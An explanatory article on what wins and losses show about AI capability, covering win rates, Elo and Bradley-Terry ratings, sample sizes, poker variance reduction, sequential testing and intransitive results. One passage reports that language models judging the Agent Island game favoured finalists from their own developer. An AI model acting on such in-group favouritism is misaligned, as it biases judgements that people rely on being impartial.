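# What wins and losses show about the capability of an AI system

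## What is being inferred when a system's wins are counted?

Competitive evaluation measures an AI system by its results against opponents, which may be other AI systems or people. Programmers have tested chess programs this way for decades, and researchers now do the same with language models, the systems behind chatbots, in board games, card games, auctions and votes between two written answers. In the simplest case, system A beats system B in 8 of 10 games. People usually want to know something about A that the score does not contain, such as whether A would beat a different opponent or whether it is the better strategist. They have to infer this, and the inference depends on the kind of contest, the conditions, and what each side was trying to do.

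### The record and what lies behind it

Performance means what a system did on a given occasion, whatever the reason. A's performance was eight wins and two losses. The usual summary is the win rate, the share of contests that a player wins against a stated set of opponents, with each draw usually counting as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × draws) ÷ games

A's win rate is 0.8. Seven wins, two draws and a loss would give the same figure. The figure also describes the pairing of A and B, not A alone, because B is the only opponent in the stated set.

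Capability means what a system can do under stated conditions when it is trying to do it. This definition follows an analysis by Harding and Sharadin. As *Just aware enough* (2026) summarises it, a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". "Would" means that a claim about A's capability also covers games that A never played, and "reliably" means that a fluke does not support the claim. Success by coincidence does not support it either, as when a system has memorised the answers to a test.

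A system can perform well on a test without having the capability being tested, or have the capability and perform badly. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates this with one student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. The paper observes that researchers who study language models almost always apply this lesson to successes and seldom to failures. In a match, applying it only to wins leaves half the record unexamined, because every win for A is a loss for B. B may have played badly, or it may have found good moves but written them in a notation that the game software rejected. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists several factors like this that affect a language model's results, including the format of the prompt, the length of the text the model has to take in, and restrictions on the form of its answer.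 Comparisons with people have a further problem, because the human participants may get instructions and practice trials while the model gets no examples.

Evaluators therefore have to infer a system's capability from its results. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, separates performance-oriented evaluation, which reports how well a system did on a particular test, from capability-oriented evaluation, which tries to estimate the hidden property that produced the score. His running example is a set of mazes. The share of mazes an agent solves depends on the mazes as much as on the agent, since they may all be trivially easy. The size of the largest maze the agent can reliably solve is a property of the agent, and should stay the same when the set of mazes changes. In a match, the opponent takes the place of the maze, but evaluators can't measure B's strength directly as they can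 a maze's size. If A wins eight games in ten, A may be strong and B decent, or A may be mediocre and B feeble.

Burden raises a harder question about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If such a machine could defeat a champion and then lose to an amateur, would it be "good at chess"? This matters in practice because, according to Burden, people evaluate systems to predict how they will do later, and anyone who saw the machine beat a champion would wrongly predict that it would beat an amateur.

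Strategic skill is narrower than capability. It is the ability to choose actions that serve one's objective given what others may do, as distinct from speed, information or equipment. A player's objective is what that player is trying to achieve, which may differ from what the contest scores. Strategic skill is only one possible cause of an 8–2 record. A may have had more time for each move. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* explains that the number of positions a chess program examines grows roughly in proportion to the time it uses. A may also have known something that B did not.

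A good result can also come from a habit that happens to suit the game. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, ran ten language models against one another in five small games from economics and game theory. In one, the Vickrey auction, the highest sealed bid wins, but the winner pays only the second-highest bid. The best policy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, whatever your rivals do. The smallest version of Granite 4.1, an IBM model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), always did so and earned the highest average payoff of the ten, 74.3 on a scale to 100. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, earned 73.8, a difference within the margin of error. The payoff doesn't show whether the small model had worked out why truthful bidding is best. It might bid the same way in an ordinary sealed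 auction, where the winner pays its own bid, so a truthful bidder gains nothing.

### Kinds of contest

The meaning of a win depends first on how the players' payoffs are related. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss, so beating the opponent is the same as doing well. Chess is zero-sum in this sense because the two players always split one point. Two-player poker is also zero-sum if the house takes no cut.

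In games that are not zero-sum, which theorists call general-sum, a player can beat its opponent yet earn less than it would have in a tie. In a Cournot duopoly, for example, two firms each choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus their combined output, and production costs nothing. If both firms produce 3 units, the price is 6 and each earns 18. If A produces 7 while B stays at 3, the price falls to 2, and A earns 14 against B's 6. A scorekeeper who counts wins would credit A with a victory in the second case, although A earned 4 less than in the tie.

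Something like this happened when Mammadli's ten models played Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or dares to drive on. A driver who dares while the other swerves does best, and two who dare crash. The 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.1 dared in 96 per cent of its rounds and had the lowest average payoff in the group, 69.6. The 3-billion and 30-billion versions never dared and had the highest, 87.5 and 87.3. A player who always swerves can tie or lose a round but never win one, so ranking the models by wins would have put the two with the highest payoffs at the bottom.

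Contests also differ in what the players can see. Chess and Go are games of perfect information, in which both players see the whole position and every earlier move. Poker is a game of imperfect information because each player holds hidden cards. Simultaneous choices have a similar effect. In Colonel Blotto, another of the five games, two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields without seeing each other's division, and the larger force takes each field. Playing well under imperfect information involves guessing what the opponent holds or intends, and sometimes being unpredictable.

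A game can involve chance without hiding information. Backgammon shows both players the whole board but uses dice. Poker involves chance because the cards are shuffled, while the rules of chess involve no chance. Language models introduce some when they play chess because they generate text partly by random sampling, so the same two models can play quite different games from the same starting position.

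Finally, a win depends on who or what decides it. In chess and poker the rules decide, by checkmate or a count of chips. In Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots, people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), the players themselves are the judges. Language models play a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*, in which seven players talk in private, make speeches and vote one another out over five rounds. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the two who remain, so a player has to survive the votes without alienating the players who will later judge it. The judges did not vote on play alone, since models were 8.3 percentage points more likely than others to support a finalist from their own developer.

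### Why evaluators turned to contests

The older way to compare language models is to give them all the same questions, but fixed tests eventually stop separating the leading models, which evaluators call saturation. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects. MMLU was the dominant general test through 2023, but it stopped separating the leading models once they consistently scored above 90 per cent. Evaluators have written several harder exams, but Murphy notes that it is difficult to follow progress from an old exam to a new one.

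Test questions also leak into training data, so a model may already have been trained on the answers. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which some models did up to 8 per cent better on GSM8k, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, than on a comparable set that had not leaked. Another study it cites found that changing the order of the answer options on MMLU could lower a model's accuracy by up to 13 per cent, which suggests that part of the score came from superficial patterns in the test.

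A contest has no fixed ceiling, because a new model can always beat the current leader. It is also harder to memorise, because the opponent's moves create positions that no test-writer wrote in advance. Chess programmers had a further reason to prefer games to test questions. A program that is good at finding the one best move in a prepared position is not necessarily good at winning against other players, which is how the Chessprogramming wiki defines playing strength. The wiki credits the programmer Tord Romstad with the explanation that practical strength depends mainly on the quality of a player's worst moves. Problems with one brilliant solution are a poor way to find bad moves. And when the rules decide the winner, the result does not depend on a judge's taste, an advantage that Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, claim for games over votes.

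Contests can still saturate. Murphy concedes that if new models stop improving at his game, the leaders will trade wins. Mammadli and colleagues point out that in a two-player zero-sum game, a player's expected payoff is the same at every equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Players who come close to an equilibrium therefore become indistinguishable by their results. In their Colonel Blotto matches, all ten models averaged between 48.5 and 50.6 out of 100, while the range in the Cournot duopoly was 7.8 to 48.9. Near-perfect players would produce the narrow range seen in Blotto, but equally poor players might produce it too. Mammadli and colleagues recommend general-sum games for tests meant to keep distinguishing between models, but a count of wins is least informative in those games.

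### From the record to "A is the better strategist"

A long enough match is almost enough to show that A would probably beat B again in the same set-up. Showing that A is the better strategist, even at this one game, takes much more. Chess programmers worked out some of the requirements long ago. According to the wiki, a valid measurement needs a very large number of games, with both colours, against a wide range of opponents, and with equal time for both sides. Chess programmers could usually assume that a program was trying to win, since its developers built it to look for winning moves. A language model learns what it is supposed to pursue largely from its instructions. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues told their poker-playing models to maximise expected winnings because a model without that instruction might protect its chips or play to entertain.

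Written out in full, the step from "8 games of 10" to "the better strategist" relies on six premises.

1. A and B played enough games for the score to reflect a lasting difference between them. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, in *How often does the best team win?*, studied a decade of play in four North American leagues and found results in baseball and ice hockey relatively random, so the winner of a short baseball series may well be the weaker team.
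2. Strength lies on one scale, so that a player who beats B also ranks above everyone whom B outranks. Heavyweight boxing in the 1970s did not oblige: Joe Frazier beat Muhammad Ali in 1971, George Foreman beat Frazier in 1973, and Ali beat Foreman in 1974.
3. B is representative of the opponents that the claim covers. A football club that wins eight of ten friendlies against a side two divisions below has learned little about its chances in its own league.
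4. Both sides competed under equal conditions. Basketball had the largest home advantage of the four leagues that Lopez and colleagues compared, and a team that won eight of ten games on its own floor would probably have won fewer on a neutral one.
5. The players completed the games validly, so that each result came from play under the rules. A tennis player who goes through because the opponent has twisted an ankle gets a win in the draw and has not shown better tennis.
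6. Both sides were trying to win. A cyclist who leads a three-week race will sometimes let a companion cross the line first, because the overall title matters more to him than the day's stage.

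## How do wins become a rating, and how many games does it take?

A win rate describes only one pair of players. Evaluators convert wins into ratings to rank many players, or to predict a match between two who have never played each other. A rating is a single number per player, fitted so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their win rates against each other. Most ratings in chess and in AI use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The scale usually comes from Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master whose system the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960.

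### From wins to ratings

The Bradley-Terry model gives each player a positive number S for strength. The chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = S_A ÷ (S_A + S_B)

Wise (2021), in *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games*, points out that this is an operational definition, in which strength is whatever raises the odds of winning. If A wins half its games against B, the two are equally strong. If A wins three-quarters, A is three times as strong. In a line of players who each beat the one before three times in four, the strengths would run 1, 3, 9, 27 and soon become unwieldy, so rating systems use the logarithm, which rises in equal steps. On the Elo scale a player rated R has strength 10^(R/400). Putting that into the formula, and writing d for A's rating minus B's, gives

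P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore predicts a win rate of 64 per cent, 200 points predicts 76 per cent, and 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Solving for d turns a win rate p into a lead:

d = 400 × log10(p ÷ (1 − p))

A's 8 wins in 10 are odds of 4 to 1, which makes a lead of 241 points.

For two players, this only restates the win rate. With a third, ratings can predict results between players who have never met. If B beats C in 6 games of 10, B leads C by 70 points. A's lead over C should then be 311 points, which predicts that A would win 86 per cent of their games. The prediction depends on strength lying on a single scale, which isn't true of some groups of players.

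Suppose A and C do play, and A wins only 7 of 10. No set of ratings now reproduces all three results exactly, so evaluators choose the ratings under which the whole record was most probable. This method is called maximum likelihood. If w_ij is the number of times that player i beat player j, a computer adjusts the ratings until this sum, the log-likelihood, is as large as possible:

sum over all pairs of w_ij × ln P(i beats j)

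At the maximum, each player's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won. In the example, the fit puts A 178 points above B, and B 25 points above C. A's expected wins are then 7.4 against B and 7.6 against C, which add up to the 15 it won. Games that B did not play in have reduced A's lead over B from 241 points to 178.

Only differences between ratings matter. Adding 500 points to every player's rating wouldn't change any prediction, so the zero point is a convention. According to Wise, chess sets it by starting human beginners at 1,000. Because each pool of players can have a different zero point, ratings from separate pools can't be compared. If a chess program is rated 3,500 on a list built entirely from games between programs, that rating can't be compared with a grandmaster's 2,800 unless enough games connect the two pools. The model also doesn't account for draws, so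 each is counted as half a win as a practical convention.

Elo's own procedure was simpler than maximum likelihood, because officials had to be able to work it out by hand after a tournament:

new rating = old rating + K × (points scored − points expected)

The expected points come from the formula for P, and K sets how quickly ratings change. With K at 32, the winner of a game between equally rated players gains 16 points and the loser loses 16. The international chess federation, FIDE, uses a K of 40 for newcomers and 10 for players who have reached a rating of 2400.

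This update gives recent games more weight, so the order of the results matters. If A and B start with equal ratings and K is 32, A's 8–2 record leaves it 160 points ahead when the two losses came first, and 98 points ahead when they came last. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for people, whose skill changes, but a single fit to the whole record is better for an AI model that nobody retrains between games. Wise shows that the update also overshoots when a batch of games is large, because it calculates the expected points for the whole batch from the old rating. In his example, a player rated 1250 scores 65 per cent over 400 games against an opponent with the same rating. The rating should rise to about 1357, but the classic update gives 8210. Wise used a K of 116, much higher than any federation's, but even a K of 10 would give 1850.

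### How wide the margin is

The best single estimate from the ten games is 241 points, but it is very uncertain. For 8 wins in 10, the exact 95 per cent interval for A's win rate runs from about 44 to 97 per cent, or from −39 to +635 Elo points. At the lower end, A would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of winning 8 or more games, and at the upper end, only a 2.5 per cent chance of winning 8 or fewer. So A may be slightly weaker than B, or so much stronger that B would win one game in forty. Two equal players would produce a score of 8–2 or more lopsided in about one match in nine.

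The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes about four times as many games. Eighty wins in 100 would put A's win rate between 71 and 87 per cent, a rating lead of 154 to 335 points. After 800 wins in 1,000, that lead would still have a range about 55 points wide.

Evaluators can also plan the number of games in advance. They usually accept a 5 per cent risk of declaring a difference between equal players, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. For a game without draws, the number needed is approximately

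n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

where p is the true win rate.

| True win rate | Rating lead | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 241 | about 20 |
| 60% | 70 | about 190 |
| 55% | 35 | about 780 |
| 52.9% | 20 | about 2,400 |

Twenty games are usually enough to reveal a very large advantage, but separating close rivals takes hundreds or thousands. Wise remarks that even a 20-point lead would take hundreds of games to detect reliably, which is optimistic by this standard. He also describes a rule used in training the Go program AlphaGo, under which a new version had to win 55 per cent of a 400-game match to replace the old one. A version that was no better would pass only about one time in forty, but one with a true win rate of exactly 55 per cent would fail nearly half the time, so the rule often rejected modest improvements.

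Draws reduce the number of games needed, because a draw moves the score less than a win or a loss does. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is the usual measure of how widely results scatter. A record of seven wins, two draws and a loss has about 30 per cent less variance per game than one of eight wins and two losses.

All of these calculations treat games as independent. Two chess programs without randomness, starting from the usual position with fixed search limits, will play the same game every time, so ten wins give no more evidence than one. Programmers avoid this by starting games from many different openings. Repeated games between language models usually vary, but if they keep following the same line of play, ten games contain less information than the formula implies.

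### Unbroken runs

If A beats B six times and never loses, the estimated win rate is 100 per cent, and the formula for d gives an infinite lead. A player with win rate p sweeps six games with probability p⁶, which keeps rising until p reaches 1, so no finite rating fits best. The interval still gives a useful lower limit, which is the win rate at which a sweep would have a 2.5 per cent chance. For six games, that is the sixth root of 0.025, or 54 per cent, a lead of only 28 points. A 6–0 score is therefore good evidence that A is better than B under the conditions of the match, but very weak evidence about how much better. The lower limit rises to 69 per cent after 10 straight wins, 83 per cent after 20, and 96 per cent after 100.

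To get a finite rating, statisticians add a prior, which is an assumption about the players' likely strengths before any games. A simple way is to pretend that the players have already drawn a game or two. Similarly, since 2024 FIDE has added two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 to a newcomer's first results. Two imaginary draws between A and B would turn the 6–0 sweep into 7 points from 8 games, which gives A a lead of 338 points. With one imaginary draw, the lead would be 446. FIDE's method for rating a performance in a single event sets the lead for a perfect score at 800 points by convention. All three leads come from the same match result, so anyone who quotes a rating after a sweep should also state the prior.

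A long losing record against a much stronger player causes the same problem. According to the FAQ of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, its lead over human players can hardly be measured, because someone would have to play it long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins. Evaluators get around this by adding players of intermediate strength, each of whom sometimes loses to the next. The strongest player's rating then depends on the results of every matchup in between.

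Often the practical question is who will win the next game. Pierre-Simon Laplace gave an answer in the eighteenth century, now called the rule of succession. After s wins in n games, the chance of winning the next one is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule follows from treating every win rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first game. After a sweep of six, it averages the win rate p over all its possible values, weighting each by p⁶, its chance of producing the sweep. A's chance of winning the seventh game is therefore the integral of p⁷ divided by the integral of p⁶, which is 1/8 divided by 1/7, or 7/8 (87.5 per cent). After the 8–2 record it would be 9/12, or 75 per cent. After the 6–0 sweep, the same reasoning gives A only a 7 in 13 chance, about 54 per cent, of sweeping the next six games.

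Treating every win rate as equally likely is reasonable when nothing is known about the players, but it would be a poor assumption for two versions of the same program that differ by a few lines of code. A tester who knows that such versions are usually close in strength might start as if each had already won 10 games against the other. After A's six wins, the tester would then put A's chance of winning the seventh game at 16/26, or 62 per cent. The rule also requires the next game to resemble the earlier ones, so its forecast would be wrong if B had lost all six because of a software fault that its developers have since fixed.

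### Games with a lot of luck

Chess results vary because players have better and worse games. Poker results also depend on the cards dealt, which cause much more variation. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands of heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, where the big blind is a forced bet that serves as poker's unit of account. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) report in *AIVAT* that professionals consider this margin huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

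Their simulations show why. When two copies of a program played each other, the standard deviation of the result was about 13 big blinds per hand. If the hands in the Claudico match varied as much, the average over 80,000 hands would have a standard error of 4.6 big blinds per 100 hands. The professionals won by about twice that, which is roughly the threshold for statistical significance. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, say that poker players regard a tenth of a big blind per hand as an immense win rate. With the same spread of results, detecting a win rate that large with 80 per cent power would take about 130,000 hands. People cannot play that many quickly. To evaluate Libratus, a later poker program, four professionals played from morning to evening for 20 days.

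Mirrored deals, also called duplicate play, remove some of the luck. The organisers deal a hand, then deal the same cards again with the players' seats exchanged, and add the two results. If A wins 40 chips with a pair of aces and B wins only 30 when it gets them, A comes out 10 ahead. A program can play both deals if it keeps no memory of the first. A person would recognise the cards, so human players have to work in pairs, with the partners playing opposite sides of the same deal at separate tables. Some luck remains because a player may fold early in one deal, so that the later cards matter only in the other, and because good players randomise some of their choices.

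A second method leaves the deal alone and corrects the score afterwards. The evaluator needs a function that estimates how many chips a position is worth. At each chance event, the estimator adds a correction:

average estimate over everything that could have happened − estimate for what did happen

Suppose the estimates for A's possible starting hands average zero, and A is dealt a pair of aces, estimated at 6 chips. A then wins 20 chips. The correction subtracts 6 for the good deal, leaving 14. If A's estimate averaged 9 across the possible last shared cards and was 15 for the card dealt, a second correction subtracts another 6, leaving 8. The evaluator knows the odds of every card, so even poor estimates give corrections that average out to zero over many hands. They remove less noise but don't favour either player.

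AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, extends this method in two ways. It treats the program's own random choices as chance events too, since if a program bluffs one time in five, a successful bluff is partly luck. It also averages over all the cards the program might have held, weighted by how likely each was given the betting, instead of using only the cards it did hold. This works because the opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted the same way whichever ones the program held. Both steps require the program's exact probabilities for each action, which its developers usually have, but not the opponent's. In the million-hand simulations by Burch and colleagues, correcting for the cards alone cut the standard deviation from 26 chips to 21, and the full method cut it to 8. The number of hands needed falls with the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT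 gave the same precision with about a tenth of the hands needed without any correction. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), the method did even better in evaluating the poker program DeepStack.

*PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at poker, reports that its version of AIVAT cuts the variance by a factor of about 30, so that 5,000 hands are as informative as about 150,000 ordinary ones. But if ordinary hands vary as much as they did in the simulations by Burch and colleagues, the margin of error after those 5,000 hands would still be about 0.07 big blinds per hand, enough to hide the difference between two good players.

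These corrections can change who appears to have won. Pluribus, a six-player poker program, finished its main experiment against human experts with fewer chips than it started with, yet AIVAT showed that it was superhuman. Kim and Sandholm accept that result, but they used the Pluribus hands to show how the method can go wrong. The corrections average zero only if the evaluator fixes the value function before seeing the results, and Kim and Sandholm tuned it on the results. In one trial they tuned it to minimise the variance, and all 14 players, including Pluribus, appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. In a second trial they obtained overwhelming statistical significance both for the claim that Pluribus had won and for the claim that it had lost.

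### When to stop playing

The sample sizes in the table apply to matches whose length the evaluator fixes beforehand. In *Here is an idea for the GUI designers here*, a discussion among chess programmers, one contributor proposed that the software keep playing games until it reached a chosen level of confidence. Another replied that stopping early changes the error formulas, so the usual tests would have to be redesigned.

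Deciding when to stop a match by looking at the score can greatly bias the result. Suppose A and B are equal, draws are impossible, and an evaluator who hopes to see A win plays up to ten games but stops as soon as A is ahead. A will finish ahead in about 75 per cent of these matches. A statistical test doesn't prevent this bias if the evaluator applies it repeatedly. Someone who runs an ordinary 5 per cent test at ten equally spaced points in a long match, and stops at the first significant result, will find a difference between equal players about 19 per cent of the time.

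Chess programmers solved the problem with the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for quality control in factories. They use it to decide whether a change has made a program stronger. The tester chooses two hypotheses about the new version's lead over the old one, such as 0 and 5 rating points. After each game, the software calculates how much more probable the results are under the second hypothesis than under the first, and takes the natural logarithm of that ratio. If the tester accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly accepting either hypothesis, the match continues until the logarithm reaches +2.94, which favours the second hypothesis, or −2.94, which favours the first. These limits allow for checking the results after every game.

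In a test of a 55 per cent win rate against 50 per cent, in a game without draws, each win adds 0.095 to the total and each loss subtracts 0.105. A's 8–2 record therefore brings the total to 0.55, well short of the 2.94 threshold. If either hypothesis is true, the test needs about 530 games on average, while a fixed-length match with the same error rates would need about 1,080. The test is slow when the true win rate is far outside the two hypotheses. Even thirty straight wins would leave it undecided, because each win is only 1.1 times as likely for a 55 per cent player as for a 50 per cent one.

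*Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for chess programmers, describes a real test in which a program's new version won 1,197 games, lost 1,030 and drew 1,959 before it was accepted as stronger. Its estimated lead was 13.9 points, plus or minus 7.6. The guide warns against relying on such estimates. A test that stops when the results look good tends to stop on a lucky stretch, which inflates the apparent lead. In this example, each side had only eight seconds for the whole game, plus a small increment per move. Developers prefer fast games because, as the Chessprogramming wiki explains, the number of games matters more than their length, although a program's relative strength may differ at slower speeds.

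The programs in the example played each opening twice with colours reversed, the chess equivalent of a mirrored deal. The software scored each pair of games as a unit, worth zero to two points. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes the same practice and says it substantially reduces the number of games needed. The counts in the guide's example imply a saving of only about 3 per cent, but the saving grows when the openings heavily favour one colour. The Stockfish project also checks for volunteers' computers whose results differ suspiciously from the rest.

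Sequential tests protect against stopping when the result happens to look good, but only if the tester chooses the hypotheses before the test starts. Each extra hypothesis tried later gives a worthless change another chance to pass. In *SPRT questions*, Blass describes a Stockfish test that was still undecided after 233,707 games, with the new version 856 wins ahead, a lead of about 1.3 Elo points. He asks whether the result would have passed with a different upper hypothesis, and what would happen if testers accepted any change that passed with at least one of a range of upper hypotheses.

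Choosing which match to report has a similar effect. If an evaluator runs twenty ten-game matches between equal players, there is about a two in three chance that A wins at least 8 games in at least one of them. An evaluator can also select games within a match. In 100 games between equals, A is slightly more likely than not to win six in a row at some point. A reader who sees only those six games would calculate a lower limit of 54 per cent for A's win rate, when the true rate is 50 per cent.

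## Does beating one opponent predict beating another?

A rating system such as Elo forecasts results against some opponents from results against others. Rock-paper-scissors is a simple case where this fails. Suppose one player always chooses rock, another paper and a third scissors. Each always beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three win half their games and have the same rating. Elo therefore forecasts an even match for every pair, although every result is certain. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, conclude that Elo has no predictive power in such games.

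### No order, or the wrong odds

Three players can form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, in which A wins more than half its games against B, B does the same against C, and C does the same against A. No ranking can then place every player above the one it beats, even with more games or a better formula for the odds.

Balduzzi and colleagues give a real example from Go. Two of the programs were versions of AlphaGo. One relied on a policy network, which proposes moves, and the other on a value network, which estimates who is winning. The third was an older program called Zen. The value version beat the policy version in 70 per cent of games, the policy version beat Zen in practically all of them, and Zen beat the value version in 60 per cent. Elo ratings fitted to these programs and five other versions of AlphaGo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. (Go has a stranger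 cycle, in which an adversary program beats a top engine, the engine beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.)

A short record can also show a cycle by chance. If three equally good players each play each other once, without draws, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so a cycle like the one among the heavyweights Frazier, Ali and Foreman would occur one time in four. Not every upset involves a cycle, either. A poker model that finished last in one contest still beat a higher-placed one.

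Ratings can also mispredict win rates when results are transitive. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that A's rating lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give an example where this is false. A beats B in 55 per cent of games, a lead of 35 points, and B beats C in 52 per cent, a lead of 14. A's lead over C should then be 49 points, which predicts a win rate of 57 per cent. A actually beats C in 90 per cent of games, so the ratings rank the players correctly but underestimate A's win rate against C. This could happen if B plays so cautiously that all its games are close, while A and C play openly and the difference between them shows.

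Including games between A and C doesn't solve the problem. If every pair plays equally often, the best-fitting ratings predict that A beats C 78 per cent of the time, A beats B 67 per cent, and B beats C 64 per cent. Each prediction is wrong by about 12 percentage points.

Elo ratings can even put players in the wrong order when results are not additive. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) studies a family of games in which the best player narrowly beats everyone, while the second-best beats the weakest by a wide margin. Suppose there are three players and each pair plays 100 games. The best player wins 55 against each rival, 110 in all. The second-best wins 45 against the best and 95 against the weakest, 140 in all. The fitted ratings put the second-best player 77 points ahead of the best and give it a 61 per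 cent chance of winning a game between them, though it wins only 45 per cent of those games. It is rated higher because it wins more games in total, and a tournament scored by total wins would also rank it first. Which of the two is better depends on whether the question is about the whole field or about the match between them.

Bertrand and colleagues deal with this by giving each player two numbers, a strength and a consistency. The model multiplies the difference in strength by both players' consistencies before converting it into a probability. A player with low consistency therefore has close matches with everyone, and the best player in the example can still rank first.

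### Copies of the same player

Ratings also depend on who else is in the pool, which matters for AI because developers often enter several versions of one model. If ten identical copies replace B in the 55, 52 and 90 per cent example, A plays most of its games against copies that it only narrowly beats and that narrowly beat C. With equal numbers of games between every pair, A's rating lead over C falls from 221 points to 88, and its predicted win rate against C falls from 78 to 62 per cent, although no player has become better or worse. A's lead over B also falls, from 122 points to 54. Lanctot and colleagues report a similar result for ten copies, with A leading C by 98 points and a win rate of about 63 per cent.

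When players beat each other in a cycle, entering a second copy of one can put another at the top of the ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues describe three players in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99 per cent of the time. Their ratings are equal at first, but if C is entered twice, B has two opponents it nearly always beats and A has two it nearly always loses to. The fitted ratings then put B about 180 points above A, although A wins 99 of every 100 games between them. A developer could exploit this by entering extra copies of a model that its flagship product beats.

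### Splitting a win-rate table

Balduzzi and colleagues split a table of win rates into a transitive part, which a single rating per player can express, and a cyclic part, which it can't. They first convert each win rate into log odds, which correspond to a lead in points on the Elo scale. Each player's rating is its average lead over everyone in the table, counting a lead of zero over itself. The differences between these ratings make up the transitive part, and subtracting them from the leads gives the cyclic part.

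In Lanctot's example, the average leads are 139 points for player A, −7 for B and −132 for C. These averages give the following split.

| Pair | Measured lead | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 35 | 146 | −111 |
| B over C | 14 | 125 | −111 |
| A over C | 382 | 271 | +111 |

On its own, the last column describes a game of rock-paper-scissors, in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each by 111 points. Yet the players don't form a cycle, since A beats both of the others and B beats C. A large cyclic part therefore shows only that the results are not additive. To find out whether there is an actual cycle, an evaluator has to check who beats whom. (The ratings differ from the maximum-likelihood ones, where A led C by 221 points, because averaging log odds gives lopsided results more weight.)

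The split also provides a test of whether Elo can fit a table. Elo can reproduce a table exactly only if, for every three players A, B and C, the leads of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. Here they add up to 35 + 14 − 382 = −333, so Elo can't reproduce this table exactly. Real games usually have both parts, according to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023).

Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues propose, keeps the ratings and approximates the cyclic part. In its simplest form, each player gets two additional numbers, and the predicted lead of A over B becomes

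d = (A's rating − B's rating) + (a₁ × b₂ − a₂ × b₁)

where a₁ and a₂ are A's additional numbers and b₁ and b₂ are B's. The numbers can be drawn as points on a map. Rock, paper and scissors would sit at equal distances around a circle, with equal ratings, and the second bracket would be positive for the winner of each pair. In the Go example, this model picks the right favourite in all three pairings. It also uses three numbers for each of the eight programs, 24 in all, to describe 28 pairings, so a close fit isn't surprising. And it doesn't solve the problem of copies, as Lanctot and colleagues point out.

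### Nash averaging and voting

Balduzzi and colleagues designed another method, Nash averaging, so that adding copies of a program would not affect the scores. They imagine two people who each choose a program to enter in a match, without seeing the other's choice. Each person's payoff is the log odds that their program wins. They may choose at random, and the method finds the equilibrium probabilities of choosing each program. If several equilibria exist, it uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. Each program's score is its average log odds of beating a program drawn from this equilibrium mix.

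In rock-paper-scissors, the mix is a third of each, and all three programs score zero. If scissors enters twice, each copy gets a sixth and no score changes. In Lanctot's example, both people would always choose A, because A beats all the others. B then scores −35 points and C −382, which are their results against A. Adding ten copies of B would not change these scores, but games between B and C don't count.

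A tiny change in win rates can also make the scores jump. Suppose that A beats B 82 per cent of the time, B beats C 82 per cent of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C has the slightest advantage over A, the three form a cycle and all score zero. If A has the slightest advantage over C, it beats everyone, the mix becomes A alone, and B's score drops by about 260 Elo points. It would take hundreds of thousands of games to distinguish a 50.1 per cent win rate from 49.9 per cent, so in practice luck could decide B's score.

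Evaluators can also apply the method to tests, with one imaginary person choosing a program and the other choosing a task on which it will do badly. Balduzzi and colleagues used it to compare 20 agents on 54 Atari video games. The human player tied for first place, and the researchers concluded that the collection of games favoured skills that programs already had. Lanctot and colleagues object that the method ignores most of the data. In their own Atari comparison of eight agents, only four of the 54 games affected the scores. When they used the method to rank 25 language models on eight tasks, 86.5 per cent of the weight went to web shopping, the only task in which GPT-4 did not come first. GPT-4 therefore tied with GPT-3.5, an older and generally weaker model.

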